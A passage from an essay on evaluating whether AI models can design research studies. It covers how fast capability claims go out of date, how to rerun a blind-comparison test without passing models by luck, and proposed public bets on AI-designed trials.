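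A claim such as "AI cannot yet choose a research design" therefore means very little without a date and the name of a model. It should also specify the software around the model and its budget, since earlier tests showed that both can change the result. How quickly the claim goes out of date depends on the measure. At TasteVal's recent rate of progress in computing efficiency, current models would be four times as good as those from six months ago. On its measure of final performance, which doubles every 14.6 months, they would be only about a third better.

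It would be sensible to rerun the test whenever a leading company releases a new flagship model, and at least twice a year. The organisers can reuse the human designs as long as they keep them private and the trials' results aren't out, so a rerun requires little more than the graders' time. But repeating the test raises the risk that a model passes by luck. A model whose true win rate is exactly 40% has a 2.5% chance of passing, so if four such models take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% (1 − 0.975^4). The organisers should keep some questions in reserve and require any model that passes to pass again on those.

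Nobody appears to have placed a public bet, published a forecast or registered a trial on studies designed by AI. Someone could bet, for example, that by 31 December 2027 an AI model on public sale, working alone for at most eight hours and $100 per question, will win at least 92 of 194 blind comparisons with designs by economists with doctorates. Each comparison would use a different question, from a trial whose results are not yet public. Both sides would have to agree on the graders and the list of trials before the model's release. A second bet, on whose estimates come closer to the trial results, could stay open until those results are published.
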